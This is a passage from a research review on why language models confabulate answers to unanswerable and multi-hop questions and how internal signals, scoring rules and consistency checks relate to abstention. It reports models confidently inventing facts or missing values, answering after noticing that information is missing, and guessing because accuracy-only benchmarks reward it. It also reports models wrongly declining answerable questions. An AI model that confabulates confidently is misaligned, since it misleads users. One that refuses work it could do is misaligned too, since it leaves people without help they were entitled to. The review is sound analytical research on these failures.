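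A positive margin means that the best answering token is more probable than the best declining token. Softmax turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the margin. For example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on a question with no known answer, so the best answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as the best declining one.

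That doesn't mean the model gave any particular answer a high probability, because many answers can begin with a token such as "The". The margin can also be negative when the model puts most of its probability on answering. Suppose a model asked for a birthday gives "I" a probability of 10% and each of the twelve months 7.5%. The months total 90%, but the margin is slightly negative, and a model that always emits its top token would decline. The models in the study always emitted their top token, and the sign of the margin matched what they wrote in 97.6% of cases.

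The researchers tested ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on answerable and unanswerable questions from three datasets. KUQ contains questions that nobody can answer, such as ones about unsolved problems or future events. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about passages that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue has multi-hop questions with supporting documents, and removing one makes a question unanswerable.

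The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.640 to 0.913, depending on the model and dataset, but it still favoured answering on about 27% of the unanswerable questions. Averages calculated from the individual models' results differ greatly between datasets.

| Dataset | AUROC | Preferred to answer an unanswerable question | Preferred to decline an answerable question |
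|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |

On multi-hop questions, the models' usual mistake was declining to answer when the documents contained the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, an extreme case, preferred to answer only 1.6% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions but also preferred to decline 74% of the answerable ones. Perhaps the models couldn't connect the documents quickly enough to begin an answer, so a complete chain looked much like a broken one. On NeoQA, however, models often answered even though the bridge was missing. How readily a model fills a gap in a document therefore seems to depend heavily on the test.

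None of the three datasets covers facts that exist but that the model never learned, such as the name of an obscure singer's mother. KUQ comes closest because it supplies no document, but its questions involve unsolved problems and future events, which a model can often recognise from the wording alone.

Some of the answers that count as failures are also reasonable. In one SQuAD passage, many of the Scottish Labour party's key figures were not returned to parliament. Asked whose key figures did return, Ministral 3B replied that Labour's did not. This counts as an unsupported answer in the study, although it corrects the false premise. In a KUQ example, Llama 3.2 3B agreed that data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis, which is vague but hardly an invented fact. The 27% therefore overstates how often the models confabulated, though two examples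 can't show by how much.

### An early push and a late correction

To find the components that set the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached adjustable gates to selected attention heads and MLPs. A gate set to 1 leaves a component's output unchanged, and a gate set to 0 removes it. They froze the model's weights and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

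They then continued training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. If a component makes little difference, its gate opens or closes with the pressure both times. The researchers call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open. They call these two kinds of components together the commit-abstain circuit, which made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of the heads and MLPs in each model.

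The researchers also added up the components' contributions to the margin from the first layer to the last. Until about 80% of the way through the layers, the total rose both when the model correctly declined and when it answered an unanswerable question. After that, when the model declined, the total fell sharply, to below zero. When the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then dropped too little to change the decision. The components that promoted commitment tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention, although the difference was small in some models.

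This suggests that models start by preparing an answer and correct themselves late, if at all. But the totals count only what each component adds directly to the final scores. An early layer might detect that a document is missing and pass this information to a later head, and the totals would then attribute the whole push towards declining to the later head. A late correction therefore doesn't show that the model detected the missing document late.

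The names of the two groups can also mislead. The gates respond to the difference between a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, regardless of which way it pushes. In an example from the paper's appendix, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as abstention-promoting, even though it pushes towards answering in both cases, and harder when the model should decline. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting.

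This may explain a result that the researchers found counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, which should have made the models decline more often, 31.7% of all test decisions switched from declining to answering, and only 3.4% switched the other way. The AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components. The commitment-promoting components evidently contain much of the information that separates the two kinds of question, probably including some of the pressure to decline.

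The components behave more as their names suggest when they are amplified. When the researchers made the abstention-promoting components up to three times as strong, the share of unanswerable questions the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions they wrongly declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effects.

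The researchers then amplified the components by up to 1,000 times. Strongly amplifying the commitment-promoting group almost eliminated wrongful refusals, but no amount of amplifying the other group eliminated unsupported answers. The researchers conclude that the push to decline is too weak to guarantee a refusal. However, in eight of the ten models, threefold amplification lowered the rate of unsupported answers, while thousandfold amplification brought it back to within about two percentage points of where it started. Such extreme changes probably disrupt the model's normal processing, so they are a poor guide to how strong its corrections usually are.

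### Using the circuit to decide when to decline

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate network to classify questions as answerable or unanswerable, using the contributions of the circuit's components. Across the three datasets, its classifications were right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than those based on the sign of the margin. Wrongful refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%.

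The effect on confabulation, or unsupported answers, varied. The table compares the two methods on questions the researchers didn't use for training. The middle column is calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall figures.

| Dataset | Correct decisions, margin → network | Answered an unanswerable question | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 71% → 92% | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
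| SQuAD 2.0 | 67% → 74% | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 70% → 77% | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |

On multi-hop questions, the network did better overall by answering more often, but the rate of unsupported answers more than doubled. It greatly reduced unsupported answers only on KUQ, possibly because questions that nobody can answer are easier to recognise as a type. It also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 percentage points across twelve models on two datasets it hadn't trained on.

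The network's success shows that the components carry useful information that the model only partly uses when deciding whether to answer. This supports the view that some unsupported answers come from how a model uses its internal signals rather than from a lack of them. It also fits the earlier finding that features for a familiar name can suppress a refusal, as in the Karpathy example. For multi-hop questions, though, strengthening the model's tendency to decline would worsen the more common error of wrongly declining to answer.

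### Can one true fact make a wrong answer more confident?

Suppose someone asks where the mother of the singer of "Superstition" was born, and a search returns documents that don't answer the question. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, proposes that giving the model an intermediate fact, such as that the singer is Stevie Wonder, can do harm, because the model treats the fact as an anchor and fills in the remaining steps from memory more confidently.

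The main experiment used 160 three-hop questions from MuSiQue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them using passages from an ordinary text search and up to three correct intermediate answers supplied in the prompt.

| True intermediate facts supplied | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

The score that rose from 0.613 to 0.656 is an AUROC. Here it measures how often a question with a positive label gets a more confident-sounding answer than a question without one. The label is positive if a second system, which searched a graph of linked facts, gave a better answer than the ordinary system. The confidence measure is based on hedging phrases and the density of names. Lathkar describes the rise as an increase in confident wrong answers, but the score doesn't measure how often the model was confidently wrong.

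When a positive label is missing, both systems may have failed, so its absence doesn't show that the ordinary system was right. This was probably common, because the ordinary system's answers scored low. Across all 500 MuSiQue questions in the study, they averaged only 0.083 on a scale of word overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. Much of the score may therefore come from comparing wrong answers with wrong answers.

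The labels also stayed the same when the prompt supplied more facts. If one fact turned a wrong answer into a confident correct one, the question would keep its positive label and the score would go up. The score would also go up if the model became more hesitant on questions without a positive label. With three facts, the prompt presumably contained the final answer, so the low score mainly shows that the old labels no longer predicted how confident the new answers sounded. To test the proposal directly, researchers would need to mark every new answer as right or wrong and count the wrong ones that sounded confident.

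The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is also small for 160 questions. By a standard approximation, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.04, about the same size as the rise. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that suggests because both scores use the same questions. But the reported significance levels compare each score with chance (0.5), so they don't establish that the rise is real.

Lathkar nevertheless proposes a law for where the peak should fall. For a chain of n hops, it is at n/3 facts, rounded down. That gives no facts for two hops and one fact for three or four hops. The results for one supplied fact were:

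| Hops | Questions | No facts | One fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 264 | 0.682 | 0.676 |
| 3 | 160 | 0.613 | 0.656 |
| 4 | 76 | 0.672 | 0.649 |

Only the three-hop questions show a rise. The paper's abstract describes a weaker peak at four hops, but the score fell there. The law also predicts a peak at two facts for six-hop questions, which the study did not test. Because the law rests on a single peak, it could easily describe only that one result.

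Results from other models give the law little support. Claude Haiku 4.5 peaked at two facts instead of one, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no rise with one fact. Lathkar attributes both results to weaker models needing more evidence before they commit to an answer. With GPT-4o, an iterative search system's score was expected to peak after the first step, but it fell slightly, from 0.575 to 0.557.

A more direct measurement comes from asking GPT-4o each question three times. When one fact was supplied, its answers to questions with a positive label agreed with one another slightly more (by 0.027), while agreement on other questions hardly changed. We would expect this if the fact anchored the model's answers, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.069), and answers can also agree because they are correct.

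The proposed effect requires retrieved text as well as a partial fact. When Lathkar supplied one fact without passages, the score was 0.534, which is not significantly different from chance. So even if the effect is real, we can infer little from it about a model that answers entirely from its weights. It would matter most for search systems that stop after finding one of the facts they need.

### Why pretraining produces guesses

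The training explanation starts with next-token prediction. A date almost always follows "was born on", so a model learns to continue with a date even when the person's birthday never appeared in its training data. If it has no information about the day, it may give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, which makes a date nearly certain to come next but no particular date likely. Whichever date it writes will look as definite as one it learned in training.

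Kalai, Nachum and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and developed it further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They compare generating a valid statement with judging whether a statement is valid. A model that generates text can also serve as a judge, by accepting any statement to which it assigns a probability above a threshold. So if valid and false statements are hard to tell apart, the model will also make errors when it generates them. Under their assumptions, its error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate when judging.

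For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they derive a limit that depends on how many facts appear exactly once in training:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things occur in the training data.

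Suppose that 20% of birthday examples are one-offs and that there are 100 million examples. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%. A model with δ close to zero should then get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, even if its training text has no mistakes. One-offs matter because the more birthdays a collection mentions just once, the more it probably omits altogether. Country capitals appear so often that s is close to zero, so the formula gives no reason to expect errors.

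*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made an earlier version of this argument. The newer version also covers prompts and training text that includes abstentions, so adding "I don't know" to that text doesn't remove the limit. Training after pretraining can remove it, though, by teaching the model to decline where the original text would have continued with a date. The model's probabilities then no longer match the text, so δ is large and the limit is weak. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

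The theorem covers single facts, not how a model combines them. It helps explain errors when the second hop is missing, because a fact like the name of an obscure singer's mother may appear in the training data once or not at all. But it doesn't explain failures in which the model can recall both facts separately, since it evidently learned them in pretraining.

### Why scoring rewards guesses

Later training can teach a model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the way developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is unsure can only score by guessing.

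Suppose a model has a best guess that is 30% likely to be right. The expected score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for guessing | Score for declining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | 0 |

With a penalty of L for a wrong answer, guessing has a higher expected score than declining only if the probability of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. With no penalty it is zero, so any guess that might be right is better than declining.

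Chains of facts make this rule harder to follow. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of identifying the right bridge, and an 80% chance of retrieving the right second fact if the bridge is right. Its answer has about a 64% chance of being correct (ignoring lucky errors), so it should decline when the penalty is 3. But if its confidence reflects only the second lookup, that confidence will be 80%, which is above the threshold, and the model will answer. To decline when it should, the model would have to carry its uncertainty about the bridge through to the end. Experiments that find several candidate bridges active at once suggest that some of this uncertainty is preserved, but not that models use it to decide whether to answer.

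Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. But o4-mini got slightly more questions right, so a developer who compared the two on accuracy alone would choose it, even though it guesses more.

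They then tested four larger models on the same questions. We can use the models' scores with and without a penalty of 1 to calculate how often each model was right, was wrong or declined to answer when the prompt contained nothing about scoring.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

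Three of the models hardly ever declined to answer, but Claude declined a third of the time. Its developer presumably faces much the same benchmarks as the others, so scoring rules can't be the only influence on how often a model guesses.

All four models scored better under the scoring rule when the prompt stated it. With rules equivalent to a penalty of 1, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that prompts don't usually specify how much a wrong answer matters. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models declined more often and still scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. Stating the rule isn't enough if a model's estimate of its chance of being right is too high.

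These experiments changed the prompts and the scoring, not the training. They show that common benchmarks favour guessing and that models can respond to a different incentive. To show that benchmarks caused the guessing, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, rewarding one for accuracy alone and penalising the other for errors. The four models were reasoning models with default settings, and SimpleQA is not designed to test chains of facts, so the results apply to silent multi-hop answers only by analogy.

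### Confident errors when the fact is available

Models can also be highly certain of a wrong answer when no fact is missing. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models had the correct knowledge and measured how certain they were when they answered. It found highly certain wrong answers despite correct knowledge across different models and datasets. Existing methods for reducing hallucinations had difficulty with these errors.

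*HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations separately by knowledge and by certainty. These two distinctions give four kinds of error, illustrated here with invented examples based on the question about Stevie Wonder's mother.

| | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model never learned the name | "Mary", with several other names almost as probable | "Syreeta", because her name often appears with his |
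| Model learned "Lula" | "Mary", with "Lula" close behind | "Syreeta", although the model says "Lula" when asked in another way |

The model should decline to answer if it never learned the name. If it did learn the name, declining avoids the error but leaves what it learned unused, so it would be better to help the model retrieve "Lula".

Implicit multi-hop questions blur the distinction between errors from missing knowledge and errors despite knowledge. If a model can recall a fact in a one-hop question but the layers that perform the second hop lack it, the fact counts as known, yet the model has to answer without it. Some confident multi-hop errors may therefore count as errors despite knowledge even though they arise in much the same way as ordinary gap-filling. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's two-hop errors with its errors about people whose mothers it can't name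 in a one-hop question.

### What fills a missing hop?

When a fact is missing, the type of answer the question calls for still narrows the model's choice. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". All three were wrong, though each sounded like a real expansion. Claude's answer had the form of a company or fund name but didn't match the initials, which can be checked without outside knowledge. A confabulated answer can therefore be of the expected type without meeting every requirement in the question.

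A wrong answer of the right type may be common for the relation (the United States for an Olympic host), associated with the bridge ("Syreeta"), or suggested by the wording of a name. The model may also stop too early and give the bridge itself, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

A researcher can test which of these sources produced a wrong answer by changing the question or the model's internal representation of the singer. Suppose a model can identify a song's singer but can't recall the singer's mother, and it answers "Mary" when asked for the mother. If it still answers "Mary" when "a certain singer" replaces the description of the singer, the name is probably a default answer to questions about mothers. If the answer changes, the researcher could return to the original question and replace the model's internal representation of the singer with that of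 a second singer whose mother it also can't recall. If the model then gave a new wrong name, and gave the same name when asked directly for the second singer's mother, that would show that it had completed the first step correctly and guessed only at the second. If it still answered "Mary", the name more likely came from the song title or another part of the wording, provided that the same swap changed the answer when the model could recall both singers' mothers.

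## Do written steps or repeated questioning catch the errors?

If a model writes "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder" before it answers, its next run starts at the first layer with the bridge entity, "Stevie Wonder", as ordinary input. The question about his mother is then a one-hop question, so the model no longer needs a second copy of the fact about his mother in its upper layers. The written name is also in the form the lower layers learned from, which isn't always the case in a looped model.

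A silent model can also carry several possible intermediate answers at once, whereas a written chain usually continues with one, even if it is wrong. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born. When it answered directly, it correctly gave Larry Elmore's date of birth, 5 August 1948. When it worked in steps, it named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson, and then gave Parkinson's date of birth. The second step followed from the first, but no step checked whether Parkinson had painted the cover.

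Written reasoning can also improve recall of single facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes most of the benefit of written reasoning on factual questions to better recall rather than to splitting up multi-hop questions. The extra tokens allow more computation, as filler tokens can, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. But when the model invented the related facts, its final answer was less likely to be correct.

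A chain of reasoning can also lead to an answer that the model never stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of where Oasis played their first show. A model could reason that the band formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a famous club there, and that it hosted early gigs by new bands. These facts lead to the right venue, but they only make it a good guess. A reader who saw only the answer couldn't tell whether the model had recalled or guessed it.

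### Comparing a direct answer with a stepwise one

Madhwal and colleagues tested whether a comparison between the two routes can reveal errors. They gave nine models 1,433 questions from six multi-hop datasets, without supporting documents, and used three kinds of prompt:

- Direct: the model gives only the final answer.
- Assistive: the model receives the full list of sub-questions and writes all the intermediate answers in one reply.
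- Incremental: the model answers each sub-question in a separate call, with earlier answers filled in and the original question hidden.

Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the sub-questions and the researchers checked every set by hand, so a bad plan should not explain a wrong answer.

The steps helped weaker models most. On the Bamboogle dataset, Llama 3.3 70B went from 46% correct with the direct prompt to 72% with the assistive one. Some of that gain may come from the worked examples in the assistive prompt, which the direct prompt lacked. But Llama also reached 68% when it answered the sub-questions separately, apparently without examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 improved only from 85% to 88% on the same questions, and on the harder MuSiQue dataset, answering the sub-questions separately lowered its accuracy from 54% to 46%.

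GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort, so it may have done hidden reasoning before giving its "direct" answers. Because Llama has no such mode, its results are better evidence about silent answering.

The researchers then made a rule that the model should reply "I don't know" if its direct and stepwise answers differ in meaning. For example, they asked GPT-5.1 in what year work began on the world's second longest road tunnel. It answered 2002 directly. In steps, it named the Yamate Tunnel and gave 1992, which is correct. Under the rule, the model abstains. This counts as a success because the direct answer was wrong, even though the rule also discards the correct stepwise answer. The same rule would reject the correct direct answer about *The Savage Frontier*, because a disagreement doesn't show which answer is wrong.

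Madhwal and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. One asks the model "Are you sure?" after it answers. The other permits "I don't know" in the original prompt and includes 15 examples, four of which use that reply. They scored each method on how well it detected wrong direct answers:

precision = wrong answers rejected ÷ all answers rejected

recall = wrong answers rejected ÷ all wrong answers

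F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For a rule that only accepts or rejects, the AUROC is the average of recall and the share of correct answers that the rule keeps. The table shows the reported scores averaged over the six datasets, with F1 before the slash and AUROC after it. The first row, calculated from each model's accuracy, shows what a rule would score if it rejected every answer.

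| Method | GPT-5.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every answer | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 0.50 |
| Permit "I don't know" | 0.41 / 0.63 | 0.49 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.60 |
| Ask "Are you sure?" | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.68 |
| Disagreement, assistive | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.75 |
| Disagreement, incremental | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.86 / 0.73 |

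The disagreement rule beats both simpler methods on average for all three models. Its F1 scores are highest on Qwen, but Qwen gets about four out of five direct answers wrong, so a rule that rejected every answer would do as well on F1. Rejecting everything doesn't improve AUROC, and by that measure the disagreement rule works best on Llama.

Two cases show what the scores mean in practice. Their counts are calculated from the rates reported for the assistive version of the rule, so they may be off by one or two.

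| | Llama 3.3 70B, Bamboogle | GPT-5.1, Mintaka |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 123 | 298 |
| Wrong direct answers | 67 | 41 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 60 | 13 |
| Correct answers rejected | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 7 | 28 |

The rule cuts the share of Llama's answers that are wrong from 54% to 12%, but leaves more than half the questions unanswered. Always using the stepwise answers would give 89 correct and 34 wrong, compared with 52 correct and 7 wrong under the rule. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For GPT-5.1 on Mintaka, a set of easier questions, the share of wrong answers falls only from 14% to 10%.

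### When both routes give the same wrong answer

In GPT-5.1's 28 accepted errors, the direct and stepwise answers agreed but were both wrong. Suppose a model correctly identifies Stevie Wonder as the singer of "Superstition" but wrongly gives his first wife, Syreeta, as his mother. It will answer "Syreeta" whether it is asked directly for the singer's mother or writes "Stevie Wonder" first, so the rule accepts the answer. A model that combines its stored facts perfectly will always pass this test, even if those facts are wrong.

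The rule is better suited to catching unstable guesses and failures to combine known facts. If the model has learned nothing about Wonder's mother, a low-probability guess such as "Mary" may well change when the prompt is reworded.

Madhwal and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can't detect a repeated error, but their breakdown makes the problem look smaller than it is. They report that both answers were wrong in about 67% of GPT-5.1's "inconsistent cases". On Mintaka, the 14.9% they report for one category can't be a share of the roughly 19 questions on which the two routes disagreed, because each question would count for more than 5%. The percentages fit a total of 47 questions, which is roughly how many at least one route got wrong. Both routes failed on about 32 of these, and they must have given the same wrong answer on most of them.

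Asking "Are you sure?" catches some of these stable errors. With GPT-5.1 on the CRAG dataset, the question had a higher F1 than the assistive disagreement rule (0.66 against 0.53), and rejecting an answer when either method flagged it raised the F1 to 0.75. On Llama and Qwen, the combined method had a slightly lower average AUROC than the disagreement rule alone, because it rejected too many correct answers.

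Repeating the same question helped much less. The researchers collected seven direct answers to each question and accepted any answer that appeared at least four times. This caught only 2% of Llama 3.3 70B's errors on Bamboogle and 5% of GPT-5.1's errors on MuSiQue, where the assistive disagreement rule caught 59%. The models evidently repeat many of their mistakes. But a four-out-of-seven majority is a lenient test, and a stricter one would catch more errors while rejecting more correct answers.

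### Signals of correctness in written reasoning

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, often follow a tentative answer with "wait" or "double-check". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether the models' internal states encode the correctness of such answers. They split the written reasoning wherever a model began a new attempt, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the answer in each part as right or wrong. They then trained a small probe to predict that mark from the model's last-layer state at the end of each part.

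For an 8B Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 on three sets of maths problems and 0.67 on logic problems. They were fairly well calibrated, so roughly 70% of the answers they rated 70% likely to be right were right. A probe trained on the original Llama chat model did much worse, so training on long reasoning may strengthen the signal.

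The probes could predict correctness before the model had finished writing the answer. On one maths dataset, their accuracy was about 65% after the first tenth of an attempt and 79% at its end. An early prediction can't come from checking a finished answer, so part of the signal may reflect how hard the problem is. The signal also depends on the subject. A probe trained on grade-school maths had an AUROC of 0.56 on logic problems, barely above chance.

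Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop the reasoning once an answer looked likely to be right, which cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use that information efficiently. The reduction supports their view, since the models had often kept working after they had a good answer.

### Disabling verification

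Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, went beyond probes and changed the model. They trained a 3B model on a number game called CountDown. The prompt might give the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and ask for a calculation that equals 28. The model writes one attempt after another and labels each, for example:

40 − 14 + 20 = 46 (not 28)

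40 × 14 ÷ 20 = 28 (this works)

The label shows whether the model has recognised a correct result. The researchers looked for attention heads that read the target number in the prompt when the model reached a solution, and found 33 among the model's 576 heads. They switched off these 33 heads and ran 300 problems that the model had originally solved and labelled correctly. The model almost always failed to recognise its correct solutions and kept writing new attempts. Switching off only three of the heads, all in the same layer, had nearly the same effect.

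This is strong causal evidence that the heads contribute to verification, but the experiment used only problems the model had solved. With the heads off, the model tended to label a correct solution "not". The experiment doesn't show whether the model would also start accepting wrong solutions, which is the error that matters most in a factual chain.

Lee and colleagues also tested a general 14B reasoning model on the same game. They had to switch off 351 heads, and the effect was usually temporary. The model would label a correct solution as wrong, then write "Wait" and correct itself. Once an attempt is written out, the model can check it again, which a silent answer doesn't allow.

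Both of these studies concern written reasoning about maths, games or logic. CountDown is especially narrow because the target is in the prompt, so the model only has to compare two numbers it can read. To check who Stevie Wonder's mother is, the model has to recall a fact from its weights. Lee and colleagues expect that kind of verification to use similar internal states, but they didn't test it. In the false-premise question about the 125 kg wrestling gold, writing down "Rio, 2016" would let the model read the bridge, but it would still have to recall who won which weight class.

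### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were worse than non-reasoning models at declining questions they couldn't answer. This suggests that written reasoning doesn't give models a general ability to check themselves. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention because they lack details, rest on false premises or have no known answer.

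The researchers compared two reasoning models, a DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They abstained less even on maths and science questions, which reasoning training emphasises, although s1.1's accuracy on answerable questions rose. In one of these tests, the researchers deleted the information before the final question of a maths problem, and the reasoning models often made up what was missing.

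Longer reasoning didn't consistently improve abstention. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens led it to solve more answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models.

As Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, the 24% is an average over only two pairs of models. Those models are also now old. Kirichenko and colleagues offer some further evidence from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved during the earlier stages, then dropped after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that scoring only for accuracy encourages guessing.

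*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) extends the result to more models. It compares reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing and told them to abstain if so. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, and this difference came mainly from four of the six pairs. The researchers attribute it to reasoning training, though paired versions can differ in other parts of their training too. No known study has repeated the comparison on the largest models of 2026.

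### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Some of these failures occur after a model has written that something is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) tested five open reasoning models on 1,000 maths problems with no valid answer. One problem uses an operation, ⊗, without defining it. In one attempt, a model wrote that the problem might lack sufficient information, then kept trying possible meanings of ⊗ until it reached the token limit. In other cases, models invented a missing value and gave a definite answer.

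The researchers interrupted failed attempts at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model correctly abstained at least once. Models could also often explain the flaw in the problem, but the researchers had asked them why the question was unanswerable. A correct explanation therefore shows that a model can find a flaw when told there is one, which is easier than noticing it unprompted.

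Probes give evidence that doesn't depend on that hint. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states could tell answerable from unanswerable problems, mostly with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues then built a method to monitor these states and prompt the model to abstain when they suggest a flaw. On the main dataset, abstention rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than three percentage points in every model. As with Nguyen and colleagues' policy based on internal activations, an outside classifier used the signal better than the model did.

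*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models notice that a question lacks necessary information and how often they act on it. An AI judge read each chain of thought and recorded whether the model had noticed. The table shows the results after ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions. The last two columns are calculations that assume a model abstained only when it had noticed the missing information.

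| Model | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Noticed but answered | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 77.8% | 63.6% | 14% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B (distilled) | 64.7% | 52.7% | 12% | 35% |

Before this training, the two models abstained on only 21% and 19% of the questions. Afterwards, they erred more often by failing to notice than by noticing and answering anyway. So the phrase "err knowingly" in Liu and colleagues' title describes only some of the failures.

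Gu and colleagues reduced the second kind by changing the order of the written steps. Their models must first write a judgment on whether the question is answerable, then solve the problem if the judgment is yes or stop and abstain if it is no. Training rewards correct answers and correct abstentions, and penalises a model for declining a question it could have answered. With this method, models abstained in nearly 100% of the cases where they had detected the gap.

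Stopping the reasoning early seems to help in general. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models typically identified missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, so the rest might be redundant. They trained four small models with a reward that penalises reasoning beyond that point. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and the chains of thought became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer ordinary questions.

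Most of the training questions in these two studies have a gap that a careful reader could notice, such as a number deleted from a maths problem. The question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition" has no such gap, and if a fact is missing, it is missing from the model's weights. A model that has learned to check the wording for gaps could classify this question as answerable and still invent a name. To train for this case, researchers would need multi-hop questions for which one-hop tests show that the model lacks a fact, paired with similar questions for which it can recall all the facts.
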